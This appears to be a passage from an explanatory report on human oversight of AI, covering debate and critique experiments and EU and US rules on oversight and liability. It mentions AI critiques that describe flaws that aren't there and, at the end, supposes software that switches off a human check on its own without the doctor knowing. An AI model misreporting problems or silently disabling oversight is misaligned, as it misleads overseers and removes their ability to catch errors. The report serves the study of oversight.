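This is the closest result in oversight research to the expertise reversal effect, and it is a reason to give practised raters less help. But even the practised raters were online workers, not professional fact-checkers. Some of the weaker raters may also have left between rounds, which would have improved the pool even if nobody learned much. The AI's opinions caused the harm, while the evidence was at worst useless. A company could therefore stop showing experts the AI's opinions but keep the evidence available for them to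 look up.

Debate is another way to help people judge an AI that knows more than they do. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which is right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using little-known developments in science and technology and people who were not experts in them. Each person chose between two claims, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, right or wrong, accuracy didn't improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

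A coin flip would have scored 50%, so debate took people from below chance to a little above it. People who were less confident at the start gained about 4 points more than the others, but that difference could easily be random variation. Confidence after the debate was more informative, since 74% of people who were at least 75% confident by then were right, compared with 61% of everyone. An organisation could use people's confidence after a debate to choose which judgements need a second look, without having to decide who is an expert.

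Other results are less encouraging. In *Confirmation bias*, people without specialist knowledge answered hard questions with help from a model that was right 75% of the time. Reading the model's arguments for both answers helped them when the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, people who did their own research online became more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

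The paper also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people and AI together had beaten either alone. It concludes that the people probably contributed facts that the model didn't know. If so, people are useful as overseers because of their domain skill, and that advantage will shrink as models learn more. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of several oversight methods, all of which worked less well as the AI being checked got stronger.

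There is very little evidence on experts, and none of these experiments compared specialists with beginners using the same tool. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared two groups of human judges, but they differed in their prior beliefs about COVID-19, not in skill. Earlier research found that AI critiques help people spot flaws in summaries and code, although the critiques sometimes describe problems that aren't there. Experts should be better at dismissing these imaginary problems, which would be a reason to leave critiques on for them, but this is a guess.

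### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules on human oversight of "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems used in medicine, hiring, education and policing. *Article 14* requires the makers of these systems to supply them in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand the systems' limits, interpret the output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. *Article 26* requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

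These rules do not apply yet. Lawmakers postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. According to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, the later group includes medical devices, so it will probably cover most AI that reads scans.

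Neither article lets an organisation drop oversight because the overseer is an expert. Competence is a requirement for the job, and the duty concerning automation bias has no exception for experienced people. But activemind.legal's *Article 26* leaves organisations free to organise their own staff and resources when they carry out the oversight measures the maker has specified. A hospital could probably give senior and junior doctors different screens, as long as it followed the maker's instructions.

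The Act is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. As *EU AI Act human oversight* explains, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The rule applies however skilled the first person is.

All of this concerns people who check AI. The two articles don't require an organisation to have AI check its experts. But if it uses a high-risk system to do so, Article 26 requires it to follow the instructions for use, which might require the check to stay on.

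In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software for clinicians from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, such as tools that add heatmaps to mammograms. One condition is that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. This condition depends on what the software shows its intended users, not on how skilled a particular doctor is. It is hard to reconcile with hiding explanations from experts to save them time, since experts need to see the reasons in order to review them.

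Neither the two EU articles nor the American exemption settles who is responsible for an error after someone switches off a check. Article 26 leaves an organisation's other legal duties in place, so responsibility will mostly depend on national law on negligence and professional conduct. The privacy organisation IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* predicts that how closely the overseer followed the maker's instructions will matter.

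On that reasoning, a hospital that switched off a check against the instructions would be in a weak legal position. If the instructions allowed it, responsibility might fall on the doctor who asked for the change, the manager who approved it, or both. A record of who decided and why would help a court assign it. The hardest case would be software that switched the check off by itself because it had rated the doctor an expert. The doctor might not know the check was off and might have been relying on it.
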